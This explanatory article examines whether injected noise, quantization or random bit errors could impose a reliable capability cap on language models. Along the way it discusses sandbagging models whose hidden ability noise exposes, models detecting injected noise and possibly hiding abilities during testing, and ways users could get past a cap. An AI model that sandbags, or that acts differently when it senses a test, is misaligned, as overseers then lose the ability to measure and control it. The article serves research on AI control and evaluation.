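# Can Injected Computational Noise Reliably Limit What a Neural Network Can Do?

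## The idea of limiting a network with deliberate noise

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. During training, the program works through examples while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. Everything the finished network does, from translating a sentence to finding a bug, is arithmetic on these numbers, and whoever runs the network can make that arithmetic less exact. Engineers mostly treat inexactness as a nuisance they accept to save memory or electricity. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, have proposed using it deliberately to keep a capable network below its full ability.

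The ambitious version of this proposal aims to impose a capability cap, an upper limit on what a system can do however people prompt it, sample from it, retrain it or combine it with tools. Whether noise can impose such a limit depends a good deal on how networks compute.

### How a language model computes

A network's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. The basic operation is a weighted sum, in which an artificial neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds up the products. With incoming activations of 3 and 4 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. The neuron then passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A large language model has billions of weights and does these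 computations in layers, where each layer's output is the next layer's input. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which lets every position in the text draw on earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a running sum of activations that passes through the whole network. A disturbance in an early block therefore reaches every later block.

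At the end of a forward pass, the network has a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. Noise that slightly changes the scores has no visible effect as long as the leading token keeps its lead. But if noise causes the software to pick a wrong token, that token stays in the text and becomes part of the input to every later pass.

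### Three ways to disturb the computation

Gaussian noise consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, usually centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, sigma, sets the strength of the noise. Noise with a sigma of 0.05 might change the two weights above to 0.53 and −0.26, and the sum from 0.7 to 0.55. Most changes are small, and very large ones almost never occur.

A computer stores each number as a string of bits, and a bit error flips one of them from 0 to 1 or back. The bit error rate is the probability that any one bit flips. How much the number changes depends on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, while flipping the first bit of its exponent gives 32,768. Hardware engineers have long introduced errors like these on purpose to see how a system responds, a practice known as fault injection.

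Reduced precision, or quantization, means storing or computing numbers with fewer bits, so that each one is rounded to one of a few allowed values. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.25, the weight 0.5 stays the same, −0.2 becomes −0.25, and the sum comes to 0.5. Ordinary rounding involves no chance, so rounding the same network twice gives the same errors. Quantization is an odd candidate for a safety measure because companies routinely use it to make models cheaper to run, and they have good reason to preserve as much of the models' ability as possible.

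Besides varying in type and strength, noise can be static (drawn once and kept) or fresh (drawn again as the model runs). Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used static noise in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. In the basic version of their method, they added one random number to every weight in a model, then ran the altered model on a full set of test questions. They tried values of sigma from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, stopping there because the models became incoherent at higher values. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used fresh noise in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They left the weights unchanged and, while a model read a chosen sentence, added random numbers to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts in every layer, at every token of that sentence.

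Static noise turns the network into a different, slightly damaged network. The same prompt under the same settings gives the same answer, so mistakes repeat, and anyone with access to the weights can study the damaged version or train it further. Fresh noise leaves the stored network intact but disturbs each run differently, so a mistake on one run may not recur on the next. Rounded weights behave like static noise. Bit errors can behave like either kind, since a wrong bit in memory stays until something overwrites it, while an error in transit affects only one computation.

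### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of deliberately weakening an AI predates today's language models. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how people could keep control of a machine much cleverer than they are, and divided the answers into shaping the machine's goals and limiting its abilities. One of the limits is "stunting", and John Danaher's account of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives slow hardware, a smaller memory and limited data as examples. Bostrom was not enthusiastic, because a machine stunted too much would be just another piece of dumb software, and one stunted too little might overcome its handicaps. Limiting data might also fail because a clever enough machine could infer a great deal from a little.

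*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same pages, describes the target as a level at which the AI is useful but cannot improve itself enough to escape its makers' control. The discussion below the guide includes a question directly relevant to noise: does the likelihood that an AI will have many abilities, all at different levels, make the right amount of stunting easier or harder to find? *Superintelligence 13* also acknowledges that stunting mostly delays the problem, because somebody less careful can build an unstunted machine.

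None of Bostrom's examples involves corrupting the computation itself. Slow hardware only delays an answer, whereas noise changes it. The policy essay Keep the Future Human lists a "speed limit" of this delaying kind among possible controls on running a model.

The idea of using noise to limit a network came from a project in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. In 2022 Nathan Helm-Burger, an independent researcher on a grant, was looking for clusters of neurons in a GPT model that dealt with a particular topic. Researchers often test such a cluster by switching it off and seeing what the model can no longer do. Helm-Burger tried damaging it partially instead, by adding Gaussian noise of adjustable intensity to the activations of 2 to 3 percent of the neurons in each feed-forward layer. Helm-Burger measured how well the model predicted a keyword typical of the topic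 when given a passage of one to three sentences that broke off before that word.

One test targeted toxic comments, using 150 passages each from toxic internet comments, harmless ones and Wikipedia articles about athletes. Another targeted athletes, using 800 passages each about athletes, artists and companies. Helm-Burger expected performance to fall as the noise intensified, and to fall most on the targeted topic. Performance did fall smoothly, but no more on the targeted topic than on the others. A further test added the noise just before the feed-forward layer instead of just after it, and the effect was still not selective.

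Helm-Burger based the proposal on the half that had worked. An outside safety-testing organisation would query a new model through an interface with an extra setting, "impairment". The developer would apply the noise on its own machines, so it would not have to hand over the weights. The testers would start with a heavily impaired version of the model, lower the impairment step by step, and stop when the model reached some safety threshold. They would then report the lowest impairment they had tested and recommend a level for public release, probably a higher one. A stronger model would presumably just need more noise.

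Predicting single keywords is limited evidence for such a broad claim. The proposal was a response to worries about models that could plan strategically, write code and manipulate people, but Helm-Burger did not test whether these abilities also fade smoothly. No one in the experiment tried to recover the lost performance, either.

A developer has already deliberately weakened a deployed model, though the known case did not involve noise. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden measures, such as altered prompts and steered activations, to make it less effective at building frontier language models, and that it reversed the policy soon afterwards under heavy criticism.

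### What a reliable cap would require

A regulator could rely on the level of impairment that testers recommend only if at least three things were true, and each would need separate evidence.

For noise to limit a network reliably, its effect must be monotone, meaning that more noise never raises the average score. If A(σ) is the average score at noise strength σ, then A(σ₂) ≤ A(σ₁) whenever σ₂ > σ₁. The condition uses the average because a single random draw can be lucky. For ordinary models, the results of Tice and colleagues fit this fairly well. They compared each model's score without noise to the best score that any noisy version of it reached, which was between 0 and 14 percent higher. Some of that gain is probably luck, since it is the best of about 500 tries.

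Noise can instead improve the performance of a model that is holding back. Tice and colleagues were mainly interested in "sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They included password-locked models, which had been trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a certain password. When one such model, DeepSeek Math 7B, was given grade-school word problems without the password, its best score with noise was five times its score without noise. Guessing almost never solves such problems, so the noise must have uncovered real ability. Tice and colleagues favour the explanation that noise disrupts the habit of underperforming before it disrupts the underlying skill. Whether noise steadily reduces a model's performance therefore depends partly on whether the model was showing its full ability to begin with.

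A cap would also have to be predictable, meaning that someone could forecast the loss of performance for a new model or task without measuring it first. A recommended release level is supposed to cover uses that no tester thought of, so a noise setting whose effect is known only for the tested tasks is of little use. The natural tool for forecasting is the degradation curve, which plots performance against the strength of the disturbance. Such curves often have a knee, where performance stops being nearly flat and starts to fall steeply. A sharp knee illustrates Bostrom's dilemma, because the noise does little just below it and the network may be useless just above it.

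Fornasiere and colleagues measured something close to the position of the knee in eight models. They showed each model two sentences, added noise to the activations for one of them, and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. All the models answered perfectly up to some noise strength and then got worse. The highest sigma at which a model still got at least 95 percent right was 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, a factor of almost 70. Models from the same family also differed, with 0.22 for Qwen3-32B and 0.04 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of this spread may arise because sigma is an absolute noise scale here, so the same sigma disturbs a model more if its activations are small. Measuring noise relative to the size of the activations might bring the models closer together. But a setting chosen for one of these models could not simply have been applied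 to another.

Finally, the cap would have to be binding, meaning that nobody could exceed it by effort. A user might try with a clever prompt and a large budget, as might someone who has copied the weights or an operator who wants to restore the model's full capability. In principle, the effort might also come from a very capable network that learned during training to shape its own response to noise. The models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested could usually tell which of two sentences the noise had hit, but resisting the noise would take much more than that.

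What counts as "above the limit" also depends on what surrounds the model. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model: more computation per question, software that lets the model use tools or work in several copies, fine-tuning for a narrow job, and access to restricted data. Such gains can be large. In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B, a very small model, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using more computation to combine and refine its own attempts. They describe a standard for testing based on what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. They do not discuss noise, but this standard fits a noise cap well. A score from one prompt and one attempt per question applies only to that set-up.

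A disturbance can be monotone and predictable without being binding. Suppose a model writes small programs, and each attempt works with probability 0.9 when there is no noise. An engineer adds noise, drawn afresh for each attempt, and each increase in the noise level lowers that probability by 0.2, to 0.7, then 0.5, then 0.3. Every other model the engineer tries loses the same amount per step, on every kind of problem. The engineer chooses the third level and announces that the model now solves 30 percent of problems. A user who can test whether a program works requests each program seven times and keeps one that passes. The chance that all seven attempts fail is 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, so the user gets a working program about 92 percent of the time, slightly more often than with a single attempt and no noise.

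This arithmetic assumes that the seven attempts fail independently and that the user can recognise a right answer. If the noise were static and the model always picked the most likely token, all seven attempts would return the same program, and the user would have to overcome the noise in another way, perhaps by training the damaged model further.

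## Gaussian noise in weights and activations

The effect of a given amount of Gaussian noise depends first on where it enters. The neuron in the earlier example has incoming activations of 3 and 4 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, so its weighted sum is 0.7. If an engineer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the weights, the activations multiply it, and the error in the sum is 3 times one random number plus 4 times another. The variances of independent errors add, so this error has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.25. If the engineer adds the same noise to the activations instead, the weights multiply it, and the standard deviation is 0.05 × √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.03.

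### From one neuron to the next token

A real neuron adds up thousands of inputs, which reduces the effect of noise somewhat because independent errors partly cancel. Their total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, while the signal grows in proportion to that number if the inputs mostly agree. The neuron then applies a simple function to the sum. If that function replaces negative sums with zero, the error disappears when the sum is far below zero and remains in full when the sum is far above it. When the sum is close to zero, the error may push it to the wrong side, making the neuron active when it should be inactive, or the reverse.

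Each block adds its output, including any error, to the residual stream. If 64 blocks contribute independent errors of equal size, the combined error is eight times that of one block. Later blocks may also shrink or enlarge earlier errors, depending on their weights. Most transformers rescale the stream before each block, which keeps the numbers within bounds but shrinks the signal along with the noise.

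Suppose the right token's final score is 3 points above its nearest rival's, and the accumulated noise gives that gap a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The rival then scores higher about once in 740 tokens. Doubling the noise raises the rate to about one in 15, and doubling it again raises it to nearly one in four. With only two candidates, the rate can never pass one half. It follows from the bell curve that, as noise increases, accuracy stays nearly flat, then falls steeply, then levels off. The fall is more gradual on real text, which mixes tokens with large and small leads.

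### The curvature formula

For small noise there is a more general result, and it concerns the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. A language model's loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Write w for the list of all the weights and ε for the list of random numbers added to them. Close to w, a standard approximation for smooth functions gives

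L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss in the direction of weight i. H is the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. Its diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the curvature in that direction, meaning how fast gᵢ changes as weight i changes.

Now average over many draws of the noise. Each εᵢ averages zero, so the slope term disappears. The product of two different random numbers also averages zero, which removes every entry of the table off the diagonal. Only the squares remain, and each of them averages σ²:

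average L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ½σ² (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + H₃₃ + …)

The sum in brackets is called the trace of the Hessian. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *PRISM* for noise in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input, and connect it with Bishop's work from 1995. They add this noise to make a model's answers more varied, and use the formula to argue that a small amount doesn't do much harm.

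If a network has three weights and the loss has curvatures of 200, 2 and 0 along them, noise with a sigma of 0.05 in each weight raises the average loss by ½ × 0.0025 × 202, or about 0.25, nearly all of it from the first weight. A sigma of 0.1 raises it by about 1. The same noise can therefore affect two networks with the same loss very differently if the loss curves more sharply around one network's weights than around the other's.

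For weak noise, this looks promising for a capability cap. At a minimum of the loss no curvature is negative, so a little noise cannot lower the average loss, and anyone who has estimated the trace can calculate the damage in advance. The approximation becomes less accurate as the noise grows, because it leaves out terms that grow with the fourth power of sigma. When sigma doubles, the curvature term grows fourfold and the next one sixteenfold. The formula also uses the curvatures at the trained weights, and strong noise moves the network to places where the curvatures are different. Finally, the predicted loss rises without limit as sigma grows, whereas a model's score stops falling once the model is reduced to guessing.

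Even a correct forecast of the loss would not show which answers change. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) made a change of size 0.00001 to a model's weights at a sensitive moment in training, then continued training for 200 steps. The loss stayed close to that of an unchanged copy, but 16.2 percent of the answers on benchmarks (standard tests) differed. Further training had amplified the change, so the figure does not apply to a finished model with injected noise. Still, the result suggests that loss is a poor measure of the specific abilities a regulator would care about.

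### What the measured curves look like

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) added noise to the weights of OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, at an intermediate point in its training. Sigma was 0.1 or 0.2 times the typical size of the weights. The pooled score on six benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell from 0.498 without noise to 0.459 at 0.1 and 0.292 at 0.2.

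Doubling the noise multiplied the drop in score by about 5.2, whereas a purely quadratic rule would give 4. This comparison is rough because the rule applies to loss, not scores. The rule clearly fails if the noise doubles again, because it would then predict a drop sixteen times the first, or 0.63, which is more than the model's original score. Guessing would probably score about 0.20, since about 80 percent of the questions come from a multiple-choice test with four options. The weaker noise therefore removed about 13 percent of the model's advantage over guessing, and the stronger noise removed about 69 percent.

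*NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) measured fuller curves than the three points above, for five open models with between 7 and 20 billion weights. In this method, a model does part of its reasoning without producing text, by feeding the last layer's activations back in as the next input for up to eight rounds. Jerge and Evans added noise to this fed-back state after the first pass and varied the noise from zero to 50 times the size of the state.

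As noise increased, the accuracy of all five models followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve. It was nearly stable at first, then dropped steeply, then levelled off close to chance. The fitted curves accounted for at least 94 percent of the variation in the measurements (R² ≥ 0.94). At a noise ratio of 0.2, which Jerge and Evans chose for their main experiments, accuracy was still within 2 to 5 percent of normal.

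Jerge and Evans call the pattern "predictable" and suggest that it reflects a phase transition, perhaps a fundamental property of how transformers reason. The data don't seem to require that explanation, since a single token with a fixed lead already produces an S-shaped curve. Fitting a sigmoid also requires measuring the model at many noise levels to find the curve's midpoint and steepness. Before taking those measurements, an engineer with a new model would know roughly what shape to expect, but not the noise level at which the curve bends. One of the five models, gpt-oss-20B, also needed a different set-up. It produced garbage at every noise level, including zero, until Jerge and Evans fed back the first layer's activations instead of the last layer's.

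A smooth average can also hide improvements on single questions. At some noise levels the models began to mix Chinese into their English reasoning, and this sometimes led to a right answer where reasoning only in English led to a wrong one. On a word problem about popcorn, the model halved the wrong number in English and got 247, but got the correct answer, 285, when it mixed in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,000 grade-school word problems with a single noisy run each and got 72 percent right, against 71 percent without noise. That difference is well within chance, but it confirms that accuracy barely changes on the flat stretch.

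An older experiment suggests how narrow the steep part can be. In *Neural Erosion*, Alexos, Tsai and colleagues (2024) set out to imitate dementia, and mentioned reducing the security risks of very capable AI as another use. They added noise on an absolute scale to the weights of Llama 2 70B and gave it questions from an IQ test. It scored about 114 without noise. At low noise the score went up and down, and from a sigma of about 0.002 it fell more sharply. In one set of five number puzzles, the model solved two without noise and one at a sigma of 0.0016. At 0.0027 it answered the whole set with the single number 22. About 70 percent more noise took the model from slightly worse to useless, at least on these five puzzles. Alexos and colleagues report that mathematical ability declined before language, but their evidence for this order is mostly individual examples like this one.

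The largest body of measurements comes from research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compared how 88 stroke patients and LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-weight model that can describe images, named the same 175 pictures. The noise was multiplicative, meaning that each affected weight w became w × (1 + ε), so larger weights received larger errors. Yang and colleagues disturbed one of the model's 40 layers at a time, in 10 to 100 percent of its units, with a sigma between 1.1 and 2.0. They used 50 random draws of the noise, for a total of about 37 million naming attempts.

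A sigma above 1 means that the typical error is larger than the weight. Even so, the mildest settings reduced accuracy by only 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the residual stream carries most of the information past a single damaged layer. At the harshest settings, the model got 10 to 25 percent of the names right. Between these extremes, the model's probabilities spread steadily more evenly over its vocabulary as the noise increased, without sudden jumps.

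The most useful finding for predictability is that pictures that were hard for the patients tended to be hard for the noisy model too, with a rank correlation of about 0.50 (1 would be the same order, 0 no relation). For the undamaged model the correlation was only 0.13. Each of the 50 random draws of noise gave a value between 0.49 and 0.51, which suggests that some items are fragile and fail first whatever the draw. The match with patients was weaker in four smaller models, at 0.21 to 0.27. It also did not extend to sound-based errors, such as saying "mat" for "cat". Patients and the model made these errors on different pictures, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the model having no representation of speech sounds.

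### Carrying a setting over to another model

If the shape of the curve is fairly regular, a regulator might hope to measure one model and apply the result to the next. Fornasiere and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero found limits from 0.004 to 0.27 on the easy comprehension test, which looked discouraging. But they repeated the test with another disturbance, and comparing the two sets of results suggests that much of the spread comes from the unit of measurement.

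The other disturbance was dropout, which sets each activation to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged. For an activation of size a, the result has a standard deviation of a × √(p/(1 − p)). This is proportional to a, so dropout is a relative disturbance. Its strength is √(p/(1 − p)), where 1 means an error as large as the activation. The table lists the highest level of each disturbance at which the model still got at least 95 percent right, and its last column uses this formula to convert dropout rates to strengths.

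| Model | Gaussian noise (absolute sigma) | Dropout rate | Dropout as relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.004 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.014 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 2.48 |

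The absolute limits differ by a factor of 67 and the relative limits by a factor of 2.7, or 1.6 without Seed-OSS-36B. The simplest explanation is that Mistral's activations are much smaller than Seed's. The evidence for this is indirect, because dropout concentrates its errors on the largest activations while Gaussian noise spreads them evenly, and a model might tolerate one better than the other. Measuring the activations would settle whether the explanation is right. The remaining factor of 1.6 still matters on the steep part of a curve, where a factor of 2 removed more than half of OLMo3-7B's advantage over guessing.

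The limit can be quite stable across a single model's training stages. Fornasiere and colleagues tested Olmo3.1-32B after each stage, from the base model through fine-tuning on instructions and preferences to reinforcement learning, and the limit stayed at a sigma of 0.07 or 0.08.

The length of pretraining on general text, the first and longest stage of training, seems to matter more. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They then added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity, a score derived from the loss that is lower for better predictions. The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer. Up to a point, longer training still lowered the noisy model's perplexity, because the gains from training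 outweighed the added damage from noise. Beyond that point, further training made the noisy model worse. With stronger noise, this turning point came after less training.

Springer and colleagues call the reversal "catastrophic overtraining" and found something like it with fine-tuning in place of noise. OLMo-1B, pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned to follow instructions, did up to 3 percent worse than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The 7-billion-weight OLMo showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. The damage from fine-tuning also partly depends on how it is done. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found less damage when the switch to the new training data was gradual. The noise experiments don't have this complication, but they cover only very small models.

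A stronger model may need less noise if its strength comes from longer training, contrary to Helm-Burger's assumption that it would need more. The assumption may still hold for models that are stronger because they have more weights, since larger models are generally more robust according to *dont just train for performance*, a blog post based on the work of Springer and colleagues. Longer training does not make every network more fragile. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), it made language models less stable under later training but made small image models more stable.

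The training algorithm also affects how much noise harms a model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares two such algorithms, Muon and AdamW. Models trained with Muon had lower loss without noise, but noise of a fixed strength harmed them more, and this difference grew with the amount of training data. With enough data, the AdamW models performed better when both had noise in their weights. A regulator who knew two models' size, design and noise-free performance could therefore still misjudge which would perform better under noise.

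A forecast could perhaps start from the network's internal state instead. Liu and colleagues had trained a small second network to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a model's activations on a question, before the model wrote anything. On the noisy versions of OLMo3-7B, it estimated scores of 0.504 and 0.456, when the true scores were 0.459 and 0.292, so it predicted only about 30 percent of the decline. It remained nearly as good as before at telling which questions the model would get right. It might be useful as a warning, but using it to set a limit would mean greatly overestimating the model's remaining ability.

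### Models that notice the noise

Models can detect injected noise and report it. In their main experiment, Fornasiere and colleagues again disturbed one of two sentences, but this time asked the models which one it was. With enough noise, every model was right at least about 80 percent of the time, and most were always right. Accuracy began to rise above chance when the noise was roughly a quarter to a half of the level that made the models fail at easy comprehension.

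They also tried a harder version, in which they showed the model a single sentence and asked whether anything had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the strongest noise that left comprehension intact, most answered yes at least 95.9 percent of the time. The exceptions included Olmo3.1-32B, which rarely answered yes at any strength, although it was good at choosing between two sentences. To check that noise does not just make models answer yes to any question, the researchers disturbed sentences in the same way and asked questions such as whether an English sentence was in French. The models still almost always answered no.

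Identifying the type of disturbance was harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B got steadily better at distinguishing noise from dropout as the disturbances grew stronger, though most of the other models improved after a few labelled examples. As far as their documentation shows, none of the eight models was exposed to either disturbance in training. Olmo3.1-32B could already locate a disturbed sentence at the end of pretraining, so this ability did not come from its later training as an assistant.

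Fornasiere and colleagues are concerned that a model could use such a signal to tell training from normal use and behave differently in each. They do not raise the concern that it could cancel the noise. A similar problem arises in testing a noise limit, because testers who lower the noise step by step give the model a clue about where it is in the test, and a model inclined to hide abilities could act on that clue.

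### From a step to a task

Most of the curves above come from short tests with one answer per question. People who worry about capable AI mostly have in mind long tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, in which many steps must all succeed. If each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. An error rate of 1 percent per step then gives a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps.

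| Errors per step | Success over 1 step | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 2% | 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 4% | 96% | 66% | 2% |

The values in the second column barely change. They would look like the flat stretch of a degradation curve, and a tester using single questions might conclude that the noise was too weak to matter. In the last column, the model goes from reliable to nearly useless. The knee of the curve falls at a different noise level for each task length, so a curve for short questions, like the one Helm-Burger measured for single keywords, cannot show where long tasks will fail.

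This is probably the best argument for noise as a safety measure. At some noise level, a model might still answer questions well but be unable to carry out a long plan, which is close to what Bostrom's "stunting" was meant to achieve. But the argument needs both of its assumptions, and neither is reliable. A programming agent that runs its code after each change can find an error and try again. If it catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, its effective error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and its success rate over 100 steps returns to 90 percent. Voting among several noisy runs can have a similar effect.

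Errors at different steps are plausibly independent when the noise is redrawn at each step, but static noise causes the same errors whenever a kind of step recurs. Suppose static noise has broken 1 percent of the kinds of step a model can perform. A task that repeats one kind of step 100 times then has a 99 percent chance of success, because it fails only if that kind is broken, while a task made of 100 different kinds still has only a 37 percent chance.

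## Random bit errors

Gaussian noise changes every weight a little, while random bit errors change only a few weights, some by a tiny amount and others by an enormous one. The size of each change depends on how the computer stores the number.

### One weight, bit by bit

Many language models keep their weights in bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. It is a binary version of scientific notation. If the exponent bits spell the whole number E and the fraction bits spell F, the value is

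± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

For a weight of 0.02, E is 121 and F is 36. That gives 0.02002, which is as close to 0.02 as the format can get. Flipping a single bit has these effects:

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0201 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.028 |
| Sign bit | −0.02 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 10⁻²¹ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 7 × 10³⁶ |

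The first flip changes the weight by about 0.6 percent. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single flip in the fraction can never change a number by more than half its value. A flip in the exponent multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2^p, where p is the bit's position, counted from 0 at the low end. For the top bit, p is 7 and the factor is 2¹²⁸.

Flipping an exponent bit multiplies the weight if the bit was 0 and divides it if the bit was 1. Nearly all weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, and every such number has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so a flip there almost always makes the weight enormous. Even a weight of 0.000001 becomes about 3 × 10³². In the next weighted sum, this one term far outweighs thousands of others, and the result enters the residual stream. When the next block rescales the stream, everything else in it shrinks to nearly zero.

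An 8-bit integer has no exponent. The software stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a step size that many weights share. With a step of 0.001, a weight of 0.02 is stored as 20. Flipping its lowest bit gives 21, or 0.021, a change of 5 percent. Flipping its top bit subtracts 128, which gives −108, or −0.108. This seriously damages the weight, but other weights in the group can be just as large.

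### Why the result is a lottery

A model with 8 billion weights in bfloat16 occupies 128 billion bits. At a bit error rate of one in a billion, about 128 of them flip. One bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so about 8 of the flips produce an enormous weight, and most of the other 120 do little. The number of enormous weights varies by chance between damaged copies. If the expected number is m, the probability that a copy has none is e^(−m).

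| Bit error rate | Expected flips | Expected flips in a top exponent bit | Copies without such a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 1.3 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 13 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1 in a billion | 128 | 8 | 0.03% |

An enormous weight may not ruin the model, for example because the activation it multiplies is zero. Suppose one in ten does. At a rate of one in a billion, a copy then has 0.8 fatal flips on average, so about 45 percent of copies have none and 55 percent collapse. If a copy with no fatal flips gets 80 percent on a four-option test and a collapsed copy gets 25 percent by guessing, the average over many copies is about 50 percent, though no single copy scores close to that.

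A plot of that average against the error rate would fall smoothly, much like the curves for Gaussian noise, but mostly because fewer copies would be intact. Each intact copy would keep nearly its full ability. A regulator who saw 50 percent on the plot might approve the model, thinking it was half-strength. But with static errors, the developer would be releasing either the full model or a useless one, and with fresh errors, users would get the full model on nearly half their runs.

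The size of the numerical error is just as hard to summarise with an average. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives the expected squared error of a weighted sum when every stored bit flips independently with the same probability. This error has two parts, one from the spread of the corrupted weights and one from the shift in their average, and exponent flips dominate both. For a single weight of 0.02, an input of 1 and an error rate of one in a billion, the root of the expected squared error is about 2 × 10³², even though the top exponent bit flips in only one of a billion draws on average. The curvature formula for Gaussian noise does not apply here, because it assumes small changes.

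Ko and colleagues directly measured how often random bit flips make a model collapse. They flipped only top exponent bits, in both the weights and activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, and tested it on four-option science questions. At an average of 1.5 flips per trial, accuracy fell nearly to chance in 10 of 100 trials. At 0.15 flips per trial, it did so in 1 of 100. If every flip is equally likely to be fatal, both results imply a probability of about 7 percent per flip, though the second estimate rests on a single collapse. Activations outnumbered weights by about 156 to 1, so the figure for weights alone could be quite different.

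When Ko and colleagues let errors fall on any of the 16 bits, Llama-3.1-8B started to lose accuracy at an error rate of one in 10 billion, and at one in a billion every trial was at chance level. ResNet-50, an older image classifier, kept its accuracy up to one in a billion. At one in 100 million, most of its runs were still reasonably accurate, but in others accuracy had fallen towards zero. Ko and colleagues suspect that the design of transformers makes them more fragile, but size may explain much of the difference. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so the same error rate flips about 300 times as many bits in a model with 8 billion weights. A bit error rate tested on one model is therefore a poor guide to how a model of another size will perform.

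The same pattern appeared earlier in small image classifiers. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, flipped bits in 32-bit weights at a rate of one in 100,000. A network that had sorted 92 percent of pictures correctly into ten classes then averaged 38.6 percent over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 37.3. The standard deviation would have been about 39 if every trial had scored either 92 percent or the 10 percent expected from guessing, so nearly all the trials must have been close to one of those two scores.

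### More flips, more tickets

If each flip independently spoils the output with probability p, then k flips spoil it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Results from two fault-injection studies fit this rule closely.

In 2024 Meta introduced the parameter vulnerability factor, the probability that corrupting a given weight, or a weight in a given group, causes a wrong output. Engineers estimate it by injecting many random errors and counting the failures. In a recommendation model, which chooses what to show a user, flipping one random bit in the top layers made 0.4 percent of outputs wrong. If each flip independently had that chance of causing an error, 128 flips would make 40 percent of outputs wrong, which is what Meta measured. In the bottom layers, 128 flips made only 10 percent wrong, perhaps because later layers had more chance to absorb the errors.

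Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected errors at a lower level. They flipped bits in the values that individual instructions were about to use on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models. They tested six small models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, in 4,000 runs each. With one flip, 21.7 percent of runs went wrong on average. For eight flips, the rule predicts 86 percent, and the measured figure was 85.6 percent.

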